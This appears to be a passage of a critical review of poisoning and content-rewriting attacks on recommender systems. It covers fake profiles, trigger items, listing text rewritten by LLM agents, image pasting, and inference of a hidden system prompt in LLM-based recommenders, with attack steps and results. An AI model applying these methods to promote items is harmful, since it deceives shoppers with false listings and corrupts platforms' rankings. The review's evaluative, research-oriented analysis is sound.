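H-CARS has a larger relative lead when the attacker knows less, which suggests that explanations can make up for some of the missing data. But the absolute gains are tiny. On MovieLens, which has 943 users, each lead over the next-best attack is less than one user on average. On Yelp, the lead is about 13 users out of 31,668, for an attacker with almost 1,600 fake accounts.

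The attack also assumes that the attacker can request an explanation for any user and any item. A shop would normally explain a recommendation only to the person who received it, so a seller mounting the attack would need their own accounts with suitable histories, just as they would for ordinary queries.

### Promoting one item through another

The second way to economise is to use fewer fake profiles. Mao and colleagues designed IndirectAD for attackers who can create very few. Suppose a seller wants an obscure milk jug recommended to coffee drinkers. Getting a coffee grinder recommended to them may be much easier. If the fake accounts promote the grinder and also buy the jug, the recommender may learn to show both to the same people. In this example, the grinder is the trigger item.

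1. Train a surrogate on part of the platform's data.
2. For each candidate trigger, run one round of a gradient attack that promotes it, and measure how much the attack's loss falls. Choose the item with the largest fall.
3. Create fake profiles with random interactions, and add both the trigger and the target to each.
4. Adjust the other interactions by gradients to promote both items, retraining the surrogate after each change.
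5. Put the trigger and target back together if an adjustment has separated them, and repeat for 50 rounds.

Step 4 minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α · L_target + (1 − α) · L_trigger

The main experiments used α = 0.5. The hit ratio stayed between 0.95% and 1.04% as α varied from 0.1 to 0.9, so the balance between the two goals mattered little.

The attacker chooses the trigger for how strongly it responds to promotion, unlike the popular companions in a bandwagon attack. On Amazon books, this choice gave an HR@20 of 1.14%, compared with 0.53% for a trigger chosen by its existing rank among the target users. Testing all 20,679 books as possible triggers took almost three and a half hours, but testing only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95% of the effect.

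The table compares IndirectAD with RevAdv, which promotes the target directly. Both attacks used WRMF as the surrogate and the victim. The hit ratios cover a group of users with similar tastes, whom the attacker chose as the audience.

| Dataset | Average interactions per item | Fake accounts | No attack | RevAdv | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 8 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
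| Amazon books | 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 5 | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 5 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Steam | 34 | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| Steam | 34 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens 1M | 233 | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |
| MovieLens 1M | 233 | 1 | 5.82% | 5.36% | 6.20% |

Mao and colleagues describe these budgets as 0.1% and 0.05% of users, but they count only the half of users whose data the attacker has. The budgets are about 0.05% and 0.025% of all users.

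The results for books look less impressive when counted in readers. The published percentages are multiples of 1/1,050, which implies a group of about 1,050 readers, so ten accounts reached 12 of them and five accounts reached four. The effect of so few accounts is also less surprising because ten fake profiles more than double the interactions of an average book.

IndirectAD also worked when the victim differed from the surrogate. With ten accounts on the books dataset, HR@20 was 0.76% on each of the two other victims, both neural networks. The choice of audience mattered more. When the audience was a random third of users, HR@20 on WRMF fell to 0.40% with ten accounts and 0.01% with five, presumably because users with mixed tastes share no single trigger.

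The size of IndirectAD's advantage over RevAdv is uncertain. In a later experiment in the same paper, again with random target users, books and WRMF, RevAdv reached 0.31% with ten accounts and IndirectAD reached 0.74%. With five accounts, the figures were 0.15% and 0.19%, a difference smaller than the reported variation of 0.05 points. The indirect route seems to help with ten accounts, but the evidence with five is weak.

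### Injecting a single user

In its last test on MovieLens 1M, IndirectAD used one fake account, the smallest possible budget. The target's hit ratio rose by 0.38 points on WRMF, and by 0.42 and 0.21 points on the two neural networks. But two sets of runs without any attack differed by 0.46, 0.21 and 0.63 points on the same three models. The increases are therefore within the range of variation seen without an attack.

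*Reverse Attack* includes a similar case, with fake accounts equal to 0.1% of the users in MovieLens 100K, or about one account. On ALS, the target items took 1.24% of the top-ten places, compared with 0.85% for a random profile. The researchers do not report a figure without an attack or the variation between runs, so this result is also inconclusive.

Li and colleagues calculated that, in matrix factorisation, one fake rating noticeably changes an item's predicted rating only if few real people have rated the item. A single fake profile is therefore most likely to work on a new or obscure item. But such an item starts far down most people's recommendation lists, so even a large change in its score may not make it visible.

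### Choosing which users to aim at

Some people need only a small push before an item appears on their lists, and others need several fake profiles that resemble them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, allocate a fixed number of fake profiles across users according to these differences. Their method, UBA, estimates Y_u(t), the probability that user u sees the target when the attacker aims t profiles at that user. It then solves

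maximise Σ Y_u(t_u), subject to Σ t_u ≤ N

where N is the total number of fake profiles.

Always choosing the easiest user can fail. Suppose, for example, that the attacker has three profiles and that neither of two users would see the target without an attack.

| Profiles aimed at the user | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 55% |

Aiming all three profiles at User A gives a total of 70%. An attacker who starts with User B can reach at most 60%, even though the first profile has a much larger effect on B than on A. UBA uses dynamic programming to find the best total without checking every possible allocation separately.

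To estimate the probabilities, the attacker can simulate the attack on a surrogate about ten times for each number of profiles and count how often the target reaches the user's list. Without a surrogate, the attacker can count three-step paths between a user and the target in the purchase records. In the toy shop before the attack, Eva has one such path to the tray, because she and Dev both bought the lamp and Dev also bought the tray. Ana has none, because nobody who shares one of her purchases bought the tray.

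Wang and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between the number of these paths and the scores from matrix factorisation. They also report that UBA improved three existing attacks on three datasets. UBA avoids using profiles on people who need no more or who are too hard to reach. But counting paths still requires interaction records, and designing a profile to resemble a particular user requires that user's history.

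### The data behind the small budgets

The next table sets out what each attack uses in its experiments.

| Attack | Queries | Fake accounts for poisoning | The platform's own interaction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free extraction (2021) | 250,000 to 1 million lists | 60 to 3,345 | None |
| Reverse Attack (2021) | 100,000 lists | 0.1–5% of users | None |
| H-CARS (2023) | Explanations for 60% of interactions | 0.5–5% of users | 30% or 80% |
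| UBA (2024) | None | A fixed total | Part of the users' histories |
| IndirectAD (2025) | None | 1 to 15 | Half of the users' histories |

The attacks that need no interaction data involve reading at least 100,000 lists. The attack that uses the fewest fake accounts needs the most complete histories of any attack except one version of H-CARS. On a platform with a million users, an attacker following IndirectAD's experimental design would need at most 500 fake accounts, but also the histories of 500,000 people.

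Mao and colleagues split one dataset between the attacker and the victim, so the two halves match more closely than a public research dataset would match a platform's current records. They acknowledge that data from an unrelated platform could weaken the attack. A test that gave the attacker an old public snapshot and the victim newer private records would measure how much of the effect remains for an actual outsider.

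## Offline experiments that rewrite an item to resemble popular ones

The attacks in the previous section needed fewer fake accounts but used more queries or more of the platform's data. A seller who edits their own listing might need none of these. Sellers already provide their own text and photos, and Wang and colleagues, who designed TextSimu, say that an attack that only rewrites the text costs almost nothing.

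Content matters most for new items. *Adversarial Item Promotion* (Liu and Larson, 2021) points out that a platform could stop merchants from changing an item's images once customers start interacting with it, so the best opportunity is when the seller first lists the item. The seller must decide what to write or show without seeing the model, and several researchers have suggested imitating items that already sell well.

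### Why popular items are a useful guide

Suppose the text of a target item gives it an embedding e′ close to a popular item's embedding e. A user with the embedding u must then have similar scores for the two:

|u · e′ − u · e| ≤ ‖u‖ × ‖e′ − e‖

The right-hand side is the length of the user's embedding times the distance between the two items. In the toy shop, Ana and the mug both had the embedding (0.777, 0), so her score for the mug was 0.60. Suppose the shop switches to text and the tray's seller finds a description that puts the tray at (0.7, 0.1), a distance of 0.126 from the mug. Ana's scores for the two items can then differ by at most 0.10, and her score for the tray is 0.54.

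An attacker can find popular items without querying the recommender, because shops publish bestseller lists. Wang and colleagues argue that the text of these items reflects what most users like and the platform's usual writing style. A recommender trained on purchases tends to score such items highly for many people, so they give an attacker a rough idea of what the hidden model ranks highly.

Resemblance to popular items is only a rough guide to what a recommender will rank highly. Shoppers may buy a popular kettle for its price or its reviews, which are not part of the text encoder's input. Zhao and colleagues found that recommenders built on language models also rank some items with few purchases highly, and their attack imitates those as well as popular items. If hundreds of items already have embeddings close to the kettle's, a tray rewritten to resemble the kettle may still not make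 the recommendation list.

### Photos that borrow from a bestseller

Liu and Larson tried the idea on product photos. According to *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023), earlier image attacks tried to change the category a classifier assigned to a product, which does not directly change its rank. In Liu and Larson's attack, the seller instead picks a "hook" item that sells well, judging by sales trends or advertising, and moves the new product's image closer to that item's image.

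How the seller does this depends on what they know. If the recommender uses a public image model Φ, the seller can look for small pixel changes δ to the photo X that minimise

‖Φ(X + δ) − Φ(X_hook)‖

subject to a limit on how much any pixel may change. A seller without access to the image model can simply paste a picture of the hook item into the photo. In one example, a photo of shoes for sale includes a small picture of Levi's 501 jeans and a caption suggesting that the two go together.

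In tests on Amazon menswear against DVBPR, a neural recommender, pasting the jeans into item photos worked about as well as changing pixels. The two methods raised the average predicted score by 4.82 and 4.80. The pasted photos put the average new item into the top five for 582 of 34,244 users. Before any attack, the average across three recommenders was about 35 users. An insider who could read the users' embeddings reached more than 20,000 users.

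Making an item resemble a popular one did not always help. On Tradesy, a second-hand clothing site, Liu and Larson used a grey coat as the popular item because it had the most interactions in the training data. The coat seldom ranked in the top five, so making other items resemble it could not raise their rank far. With one recommender, both methods lowered the average score. A seller who chose the popular item from sales figures alone could easily make the same mistake.

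The test also made the attack easier. Liu and Larson added each new item to 1,000 candidates that another model had already chosen for the user, to represent a platform that gives new items a trial. An item that has to be selected as a candidate faces far more competition. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues described earlier, targets competed with the full catalogue, and copying a bestseller's photo left the hit ratio close to zero.

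### Text attacks before TextSimu

In 2024, two groups tested whether a seller could do the same by changing an item's text. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues changed only product titles. The table shows how often the average target item appeared in a user's top 50 recommendations on Recformer, which represents each item entirely by its text.

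| Change to the title | Sports | Beauty | Toys | Average queries per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28% | 0.46% | 0.44% | None |
| Positive words added at the end | 0.24% | 0.39% | 0.44% | None |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT to be more attractive | 0.29% | 0.58% | 0.55% | None |
| Synonyms chosen by trial and error | 1.55% | 2.84% | 2.23% | 84–104 |

Adding praise such as "amazing" had no effect or a negative one, and rewriting the text to be more attractive helped a little. Large gains came only from trying many substitutions and keeping those that raised the item's score. The four search methods averaged between 33 and 209 queries per item. These queries are more informative than an outsider's would be, because they show changes in the model's scores and the attack aims to raise the average score over many users. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that querying large real-world recommenders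 is difficult.

Titles tuned to one model helped on another only if both used the same underlying language model. Titles tuned on TALLRec or CoLLM, which both use LLaMA, roughly halved the exposure of sports items on Recformer, from 0.20% to about 0.10%. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a seller who guesses the wrong model could lose exposure. They conflict with the claim in *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) that malicious item texts transfer between recommenders built on language models.

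Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, trained a language model to write descriptions that rank well. Their method, ATR, first trains a small model on the platform's product descriptions so that it learns how people write about such items. It then continues training with a second goal:

L = L_text + Σ max(s_max(u) − s(u, i) + 0.01, 0)

The L_text term keeps the rewritten description fluent. In the sum, s(u, i) is user u's score for target item i, and s_max(u) is the user's highest score for any item. The penalty is zero once the target would rank first by a margin of 0.01. A variant gives a larger language model a few of these rewritten descriptions as examples. Its text is more fluent but usually less effective.

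The next table gives the average rank of the target books on Amazon data, where lower is better. GPT-4 rewrote descriptions without any ranking goal.

| Recommender | Original text | GPT-4 | ATR, black-box | ATR, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 542.5 | 579.4 | 385.0 | 366.0 |
| UniSRec | 552.1 | 522.8 | 456.5 | 394.8 |
| AMR | 549.0 | 542.6 | 529.2 | 497.1 |
| FDSA | 550.4 | 549.7 | 540.1 | 514.7 |

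ATR made little difference on FDSA, which Oh and colleagues attribute to that model's reliance on item codes. A better average rank does not always bring more top-20 places. On AMR, the black-box attack improved the target books' average rank, but their share of top-20 places fell from 9.1% to 8.2%. On HybridMF, the share rose from 11% to 55%. The targets were only 1% of the books but held about a tenth of the places before the attack, which suggests that they were ranked against only about a tenth of the catalogue.

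The main attraction of this attack is that it injects no fake users, but the black-box version still relies on them to train a surrogate model, which the attacker needs to calculate the penalty. Oh and colleagues allow up to 5,000 fake users for this training, with 50 interactions or queries each, or 250,000 in total. The attacker also has to know what type of recommender the platform uses.

Newer language models have not made plain rewriting much more effective. In *PACT*, Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 4 31B rewrite 300 news headlines to be more engaging without changing their meaning. Across three recommenders, the headlines moved up in 50–51% of cases, about what random changes would produce. The figure was 52–56% for ATR and 57–61% for LANCE, which learns from a recommender's feedback which rewrites rank well. But on two of the three recommenders, LANCE put fewer of the target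 articles in readers' top 50 than plain rewriting did, because most of its upward moves were in parts of the ranking that readers don't see.

### How TextSimu writes a listing

Like ATR, TextSimu addresses the problem that a language model can write attractive text but has no information about which text a particular recommender ranks highly. ATR gets this information from a surrogate, whereas TextSimu gets it from the platform's popular items and then revises the text using limited feedback.

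1. Collect the text of popular items from the platform or from social media.
2. Encode these texts and the target's text with a small public language model, Gemma 2B, and measure how similar they are. The closest popular item becomes the reference.
3. Take the 50 most similar popular items and extract keywords from their text with TextRank, an algorithm that scores words by how they connect to other words. A language model then removes general words and keeps the appealing ones, leaving 20.
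4. Have five language-model agents rewrite the target's text. Each has a different persona, such as a lover of luxury or someone interested in technical details. Each agent follows the reference item's style and works in the keywords.
5. Merge the five versions into one, put it into the recommender and check whether the target appears in more recommendations.
6. Let the agents discuss the result. TextSimu picks an agent at random, which reads the earlier versions and the feedback and either proposes a new version or passes. After several turns, the new text goes into the recommender.
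7. Stop when the feedback is good enough or the discussion reaches its limit.

Wang and colleagues draw the keywords from 50 items because a single reference item might be popular for reasons specific to it. They use several agents because one rewrite can turn out badly and because different personas may appeal to different customers.

The keyword step is easiest to follow with a small example. Suppose the seller of a bamboo tea tray finds four popular items with these titles:

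- handmade ceramic teapot
- handmade ceramic mug
- ceramic tea set
- handmade tea kettle

TextRank links words that appear next to each other. If each pair counts once, "ceramic" has links to "handmade", "teapot", "mug" and "tea". "Tea" has links to "ceramic", "set", "handmade" and "kettle". "Handmade" has only two, to "ceramic" and "tea", and the other words have one each. Every word then shares its score equally among its neighbours, and the algorithm repeats this until the scores settle. In the usual version,

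score(w) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ score(v) / links(v)

where the sum runs over the neighbours v of word w, and links(v) is the number of links that v has.

| Word | Number of titles | Links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ceramic | 3 | 4 | 1.91 |
| tea | 2 | 4 | 1.91 |
| handmade | 3 | 2 | 0.96 |
| teapot, mug, set, kettle | 1 each | 1 each | 0.56 each |

"Handmade" appears in more titles than "tea" but gets half the score because it keeps appearing with the same words. The algorithm gives higher scores to words that sellers combine with many others, and these are not always the most frequent words.

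The language model might then drop "tea" as too general and keep "ceramic" and "handmade". If the tray is factory-made from bamboo, neither word describes it. An honest seller could still write that the tray goes well with ceramic teapots, but the keyword step does not distinguish that sentence from a false one.

### Results on four recommenders

Wang and colleagues tested TextSimu on three Amazon datasets, covering beauty products, musical instruments and office supplies, against four ID-free victim models. They chose target items from the less popular part of each catalogue and used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, to rewrite the items' text. The table shows HR@50 for TextSimu and for the fine-tuned version of ATR. The last row gives the chance that a randomly ranked item would reach the top 50.

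| Recommender | Beauty, ATR | Beauty, TextSimu | Instruments, ATR | Instruments, TextSimu | Office, ATR | Office, TextSimu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRec | 0.87% | 2.81% | 0.84% | 1.61% | 0.35% | 0.88% |
| ZESRec | 0.97% | 3.15% | 0.93% | 2.83% | 0.55% | 0.91% |
| UniSRec | 3.14% | 5.11% | 2.13% | 5.12% | 0.64% | 1.01% |
| Recformer | 5.88% | 7.42% | 3.45% | 5.44% | 0.76% | 1.25% |
| Random position | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

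TextSimu did better than ATR in all twelve comparisons. On the beauty data, it reached more than three times as many shoppers as ATR on MoRec and ZESRec, but only about a quarter more on Recformer. Wang and colleagues rank the four models by how heavily they rely on text, with Recformer first and MoRec last. Both attacks worked better the more a model relied on text.

The results for office supplies may be the most impressive, although they look the weakest. Among 202,514 items, HR@50 was 36 to 51 times the chance level, compared with 5 to 14 times for beauty products. If the rate on Recformer held for all 640,066 users, one rewritten listing would reach about 8,000 of them without any fake accounts. In the SharpAP experiment on Amazon books, 526 fake accounts reached 16 additional people, although that experiment counted only the top 20.

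For comparison, the researchers ran attacks that change only a few words. Replacing important words with synonyms, as TextFooler does, gave an HR@50 of at most 0.12% on the beauty data, well below chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that small changes lose their effect in the recommender's further layers. That conclusion may be too broad, because the attack from Zhang and colleagues also changes only a few words and reached 2.94% on Recformer in the same comparison. That attack tests each substitution on the recommender and keeps the ones that work.

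Some of the published figures should be read with care. The office dataset lists fewer interactions (567,040) than users, so either some users have no recorded purchases or one of the numbers is wrong. Beauty users average only 1.5 interactions each. With such short histories, a recommender has to rely mostly on text, and a platform with fuller records might be harder to influence. The NDCG figures are also inconsistent with the hit ratios. With one target, NDCG@50 must be between 0.18 and 1 times HR@50. For TextSimu on MoRec, that means between 0.005 and 0.028, but the published value is 0.098, and a note about scaling by a thousand does not bring it into range. The results therefore do not reliably indicate whether the item ranked near the top or bottom of the list.

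Adding fake profiles with random companion items raised TextSimu's hit ratio by 18–55% on the beauty and instrument data. Bandwagon profiles raised it by 11–41% and did worse than random ones in seven of eight cases. The rewritten text may already have placed the target near popular items, leaving less for the bandwagon profiles to add. Wang and colleagues do not report how many profiles they used, so the number of extra interactions is unknown.

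The attack did not depend on a powerful language model. The table shows HR@50 on the beauty data with four models as the writer.

| Language model | MoRec | ZESRec | UniSRec | Recformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.81% | 3.15% | 5.11% | 7.42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.58% | 3.33% | 6.71% | 8.57% |
| ChatGLM2 6B | 2.01% | 2.31% | 5.67% | 6.66% |
| Gemma 2B | 1.81% | 2.16% | 5.32% | 6.43% |

Llama 3 8B, which anyone can download, beat GPT-4o mini on three of the four recommenders. Even Gemma 2B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, did slightly better than GPT-4o mini on UniSRec. Providers of commercial language models could therefore do little to prevent this attack by refusing requests, which look harmless anyway.

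The same comparison is the source of Wang and colleagues' finding that knowing the victim model helps only a little. However, the table has no row labelled white-box, so there is less evidence for this finding than for their other results.

### How much of the gain comes from imitation

TextSimu combines a reference item, keywords, several agents and feedback, but Wang and colleagues did not test the attack with any of these removed. They describe simpler prompts that leave out the keywords or the reference but give no hit ratios for them. Their comparison includes an attack called Copycat, which replaces the target's text with that of a randomly chosen item and reached between 0.22% and 0.64% on the beauty data. Copying a bestseller's text would have been more informative. An ID-free recommender gives items with identical text identical scores, so this test would have shown how far perfect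 imitation can raise an item's ranking.

In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues ran a more direct test on short videos in November 2026. Their attacker promotes a new video to a group of viewers with unrelated interests by changing its cover and title but not the video itself. A language model proposes captions based on titles popular with that group, and the attacker adds hashtags from the same source. The attacker can also recolour the cover or add a sticker cut from a popular one. A search tries 120 combinations, then adjusts the position, size and colours of the best one, using 200 queries in total.

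The researchers then repeated the search using random words instead of the captions and hashtags. The next table shows how far the video rose in the ranking, in percentage points of the catalogue, on three versions of the recommender.

| | CLIP | SigLIP | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from popular titles | 34.3 | 32.0 | 19.3 |
| Random words | 26.3 | 25.7 | 12.2 |
| Words from popular titles, measured on other viewers | 26.2 | 25.6 | 9.3 |

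Random words achieved between 63% and 80% of the full gain, so most of the effect came from searching for any visible change that the recommender overrates. Imitating popular items added 6 to 8 points. The experiment may slightly understate imitation's share, because the random version replaced only the words and may have kept stickers and colours taken from popular covers.

This result doesn't apply directly to product descriptions, but it suggests other explanations for TextSimu's success. One is length, since the soap description in Wang and colleagues' published example grows from about 40 words to more than 100. Another is the feedback, which could favour wording that succeeds by chance, wherever the keywords come from. Running TextSimu with randomly chosen reference items and the same number of feedback rounds would separate these explanations.

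Other evidence suggests that imitation can work with little or no feedback. Liu and Larson used no feedback, yet their pasted photos reached hundreds of users in one test. In the video experiment, the attacker chose an edit by testing edits on a surrogate, without querying the victim model, and the chosen edit gained 24.0 points. Because of that testing, the attack did not depend on imitation alone.

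### What the feedback rounds cost

Wang and colleagues write that TextSimu sends "a limited number" of queries to the recommender, but they don't report that number, how many rounds of discussion the agents had, or how many accounts observed the results. Readers would need these figures to check the attack's main advantage, which is that it requires few resources.

By a rough calculation, a text that reaches 2.81% of users, as on MoRec with the beauty data, would appear on none of the lists shown to 50 observing accounts 24% of the time. For a text that reaches 0.88% of users, as on office supplies, this would happen 64% of the time. To tell a text that reaches 2% of users from one that reaches 3%, an attacker would need about 2,000 lists for each version, or somewhat fewer if the same accounts viewed both.

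The attack injects no fake purchases to promote the item, but the observing accounts still need purchase histories, which cost money and could expose the seller.

Each round also depends on the platform starting to use the new text, and the paper is inconsistent about when this happens. Under its formal definition, a new description could take effect as soon as the platform encodes it. In the experiments as reported, however, the rewritten text goes into the training data, so the seller would have to wait for retraining after each revision.

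A seller could avoid all of this by stopping after the agents' first merged version. This attack would use only public pages and no queries, and it may be the one a real seller is most likely to use. Wang and colleagues give no results for it.

### When rewriting becomes more than marketing

Zhao and colleagues later objected that imitating popular items often misrepresents the target or misleads readers, which makes the text easy for users and moderators to spot. The published soap example supports them. The original listing is for an inexpensive lavender soap with aloe vera and vitamin E. The closest popular item is a French soap that its seller describes as artisanal and quad-milled. By the end of the discussion, the cheaper soap's listing also describes it as artisanal, handcrafted and quad-milled. The original text supports none of these claims, and "quad-milled" is a factual claim about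 how the soap was made. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write in their analysis of the example that the final text keeps the original's core information.

In their own attack, PUDA, Zhao and colleagues limit how far a title may change. The new title's meaning must stay close to the original's, as measured by a language model's embeddings, and on the beauty data at least 70% of the distinct words across the two titles must appear in both. Such limits can still allow a false title. For example, changing "bamboo tea tray" to "handmade bamboo tea tray" keeps three of four words, or 75%, and barely changes the meaning, but the new title is false if a machine made the tray.

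Oh and colleagues took the opposite view of accuracy in 2024, arguing that the invented details they found in some of ATR's rewrites matter less in an attack because the attacker mainly wants a higher rank. They also asked five people which of three versions of a description seemed most realistic, and they report that these judges preferred ATR's text. The judges chose ATR's version 32 times and a GPT-2 version 9 times. Each judge saw 20 sets of descriptions, so they presumably chose the original the other 59 times and could often tell that something had changed.

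False claims most clearly distinguish an attack from ordinary marketing, but researchers disagree about whether an attack requires them. Wang and colleagues define their attacker as someone who writes untrue text to increase sales. Chen and colleagues also count rewriting a headline as an attack when it changes only the tone and keeps every fact. By that definition, an editor who rewrites a dull headline to attract readers differs from an attacker only in whether they are trying to influence people or the ranking model, which a platform cannot observe.

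Liu and Larson's example of jeans pasted into a photo of shoes falls in between. The photo accurately shows the shoes that buyers will receive. Clothing catalogues often picture shoes with trousers, and a seller could get a similar effect by photographing a model wearing both. But the seller chose the jeans because they rank well, and someone looking for jeans may be shown shoes instead.

One way to distinguish an attack from ordinary marketing is to ask whether the change gives shoppers useful information. If a seller changes "tray" to "bamboo tea tray", the new title gives both the shopper and the recommender accurate information, and the tray deserves its better position among tea lovers. The random words in the video experiment gave viewers no information about the video, yet they still lifted it by up to 26 points.

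Platforms are unlikely to notice these rewrites by monitoring overall accuracy. When Oh and colleagues rewrote 1% of book descriptions, HybridMF's prediction error went from 0.76821 to 0.76816. Zhang and colleagues changed the titles of 10% of products and also found almost no loss of accuracy. Neither experiment covers a marketplace where most sellers rewrite their listings to resemble the same bestsellers. Descriptions would then become more alike, giving an ID-free recommender less information to tell products apart.

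## Offline experiments on recommenders built on language models

The recommenders in the TextSimu experiments used language models only to turn item text into numbers. Other recommenders let a language model choose the items. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these systems rely more on item text, so attackers can promote or demote an item through its description.

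### From a written history to a recommendation

The platform writes out a user's history as text and places it after the system prompt, an instruction that users normally don't see. The platform may also include a few example histories, each followed by the item the person chose next. The language model then continues the text with an item's title. If Ana's history lists a kettle and a teapot, the model might continue with "mug".

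A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a title is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose each word of "bamboo tea tray" is one token. If the model gives "bamboo" a probability of 0.2 after Ana's history, "tea" 0.5 after "bamboo", and "tray" 0.9 after both, the title's probability is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. A seller can change these probabilities by rewording the title. If the platform also trains the model further on its own users' histories, fake profiles affect the result too.

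The attacker also does not know the system prompt, which affects both levels of the attacker's problem because the platform uses it to train the model and to make recommendations. CheatAgent, a 2024 attack, modifies the prompt, but Zhao and colleagues do not let their attacker do this. *GuardAgent* (2026), a paper on detecting promoted items in these recommenders, similarly limits its attacker to public data, queries and visible recommendations.

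### Guessing the prompt and copying the model

PUDA, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the SIGIR conference in July 2026, first builds a substitute for the hidden prompt and then a surrogate model that follows it.

1. Show GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, some real histories and the item each person chose next, and have it propose instructions that could connect the two.
2. Score each instruction by how often the surrogate, following it, predicts the real next item.
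3. Keep the best instruction, combine the two best into new ones, and create variations of several good ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the best score stops improving.
5. Alter the real histories by swapping, deleting or cutting out items. Query the victim model once with each altered history and save its recommendation.
6. Train the surrogate on the real and altered histories, using the winning instruction.

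Step 2 compares the surrogate's predictions with people's real choices, not with the victim model's recommendations. The search finds an instruction that helps the surrogate predict those choices well, but this instruction could be quite different from the platform's own prompt. The attacker also needs a surrogate to score the instructions and the winning instruction to train the surrogate, and the paper doesn't fully explain how the attacker gets started.

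In step 6, training minimises

L = −(1/n) Σ log S(yₜ | P*, s, earlier tokens)

where s is a history, P* is the inferred instruction, and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the next item's title. S is the probability that the surrogate gives to each token. With the probabilities above, "bamboo tea tray" has a loss of 0.80. If training raises the probability of "bamboo" from 0.2 to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.44.

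Zhao and colleagues do not report the total number of queries. If the attacker's 20% of the interactions comes from a fifth of the users in the Beauty dataset, the attacker has about 8,000 histories, and querying one altered version of each would take about 8,000 queries.

The surrogate's rankings matched the victim's more often for the top 50 or 100 items than for the top five, so they are better at predicting which items the victim ranks fairly high than which it ranks first. Zhao and colleagues did not test a victim from outside the surrogate's Llama family, where the title attack by Zhang, Liu and colleagues had failed to transfer.

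### Rewriting the title and adding fake histories

PUDA then changes the target's title and adds fake histories. GPT-4o rewrites the title to resemble those of popular items and items that the surrogate recommends often. The word-overlap limit is 70% on Beauty and 30% on the Goodreads book and Steam games data, where titles are shorter.

If no attempt meets these limits, PUDA returns the best one it has. The paper's example from Beauty appears to miss the 70% limit on shared words. The original title is "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray". It and the new title share only 5 of their 11 distinct words, or 45%. Counting "water proof" and "waterproof" as the same word raises this to 67%, which is still too low. The new title also calls the pencil long-wearing, which the original does not.

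Each fake history starts with a popular item. The attacker then builds a pool of candidates from the surrogate's top recommendations, the target items and the most popular items. The attacker computes a text embedding of the history with each candidate added in turn, and keeps the candidate that brings the embedding closest to the average for real histories. This repeats until the history reaches its set length.

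The attack aims to link the target with popular items in plausible histories. However, the published rule does not reward including the target, so it selects the target only if doing so makes the history more typical than the other candidates would.

### PUDA's results in numbers of hits

Zhao and colleagues chose five of the least popular items in each dataset as targets. The table compares PUDA's HR@50 with that of attacks that make small changes to the target's title. Two rows show attacks that combine these changes with random fake profiles. The last row gives the chance that one randomly ranked item would reach the top 50 of the full catalogue.

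| Attack | Fake profiles | Beauty | Goodreads | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.0317% | 0% | 0.0843% |
| Synonyms | No | 0.0159% | 0.0587% | 0.1055% |
| Added punctuation | No | 0.0238% | 0.0657% | 0.1265% |
| Added punctuation | Yes | 0.0318% | 0.0552% | 0.1470% |
| Typing errors | Yes | 0.0450% | 0.0375% | 0.1300% |
| PUDA | Yes | 0.0927% | 0.0657% | 0.1635% |
| Random position | | 0.0917% | 1.2321% | 0.1558% |

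PUDA almost tripled the hit ratio on Beauty and almost doubled it on Steam. But on both datasets, it raised very unpopular items only to about the exposure a random ranking would give them. On Goodreads, these items remained far below that level. Adding punctuation to the titles, without any fake accounts, worked just as well as PUDA on Goodreads.

The paper does not define what its percentages count. If they count users, PUDA reached about 25 more of Beauty's 40,226 users with about 805 fake accounts. The published values suggest a different unit, because on Beauty they mostly rise in steps of about 0.004 percentage points, which would fit about 25,200 test cases. With that many cases, hits would have risen from 8 to 23. On Goodreads, the steps fit about 10,650 cases, more than the dataset's 6,031 users, so each case may pair a user with a target item.

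By the same reasoning, PUDA and the punctuation attack each produced seven hits on Goodreads. On Steam, PUDA used 598 fake accounts to raise the number of hits from 8 to about 16. The results are averages of three runs, but the table does not show how much the runs differed. With so few hits, a few more or fewer could change how the attacks rank.

The Beauty results also contain an error. PUDA's NDCG@10 (0.0408%) is higher than its HR@10 (0.0405%), which is impossible under the usual definitions.

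### How much a hidden prompt protects

Zhao and colleagues conclude that these recommenders remain vulnerable even when the platform protects both the prompt and the model. Their experiments offer limited support for this, since the attack gained some exposure without access to either. The experiments did not measure how much protection the hidden prompt provided.

The researchers compared their search with two other automatic methods of finding prompts, RLPrompt and APE. PUDA's instructions produced surrogates that agreed more closely with the victim, and they led to higher hit ratios. But the paper does not compare the inferred prompt with the real one. It also does not report an attack designed with the real prompt, which would show how much the attacker loses by not knowing it, or one designed with a plain one-sentence instruction, which would show whether the search is worth the effort.

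Hiding the prompt may be a weak barrier to attack. The victim model in these experiments trained on real histories and could learn the task from them, so the exact wording of the instruction may have mattered little. An attacker with query access can also observe the prompt's effects without reading it, because the platform applies the prompt to every query.

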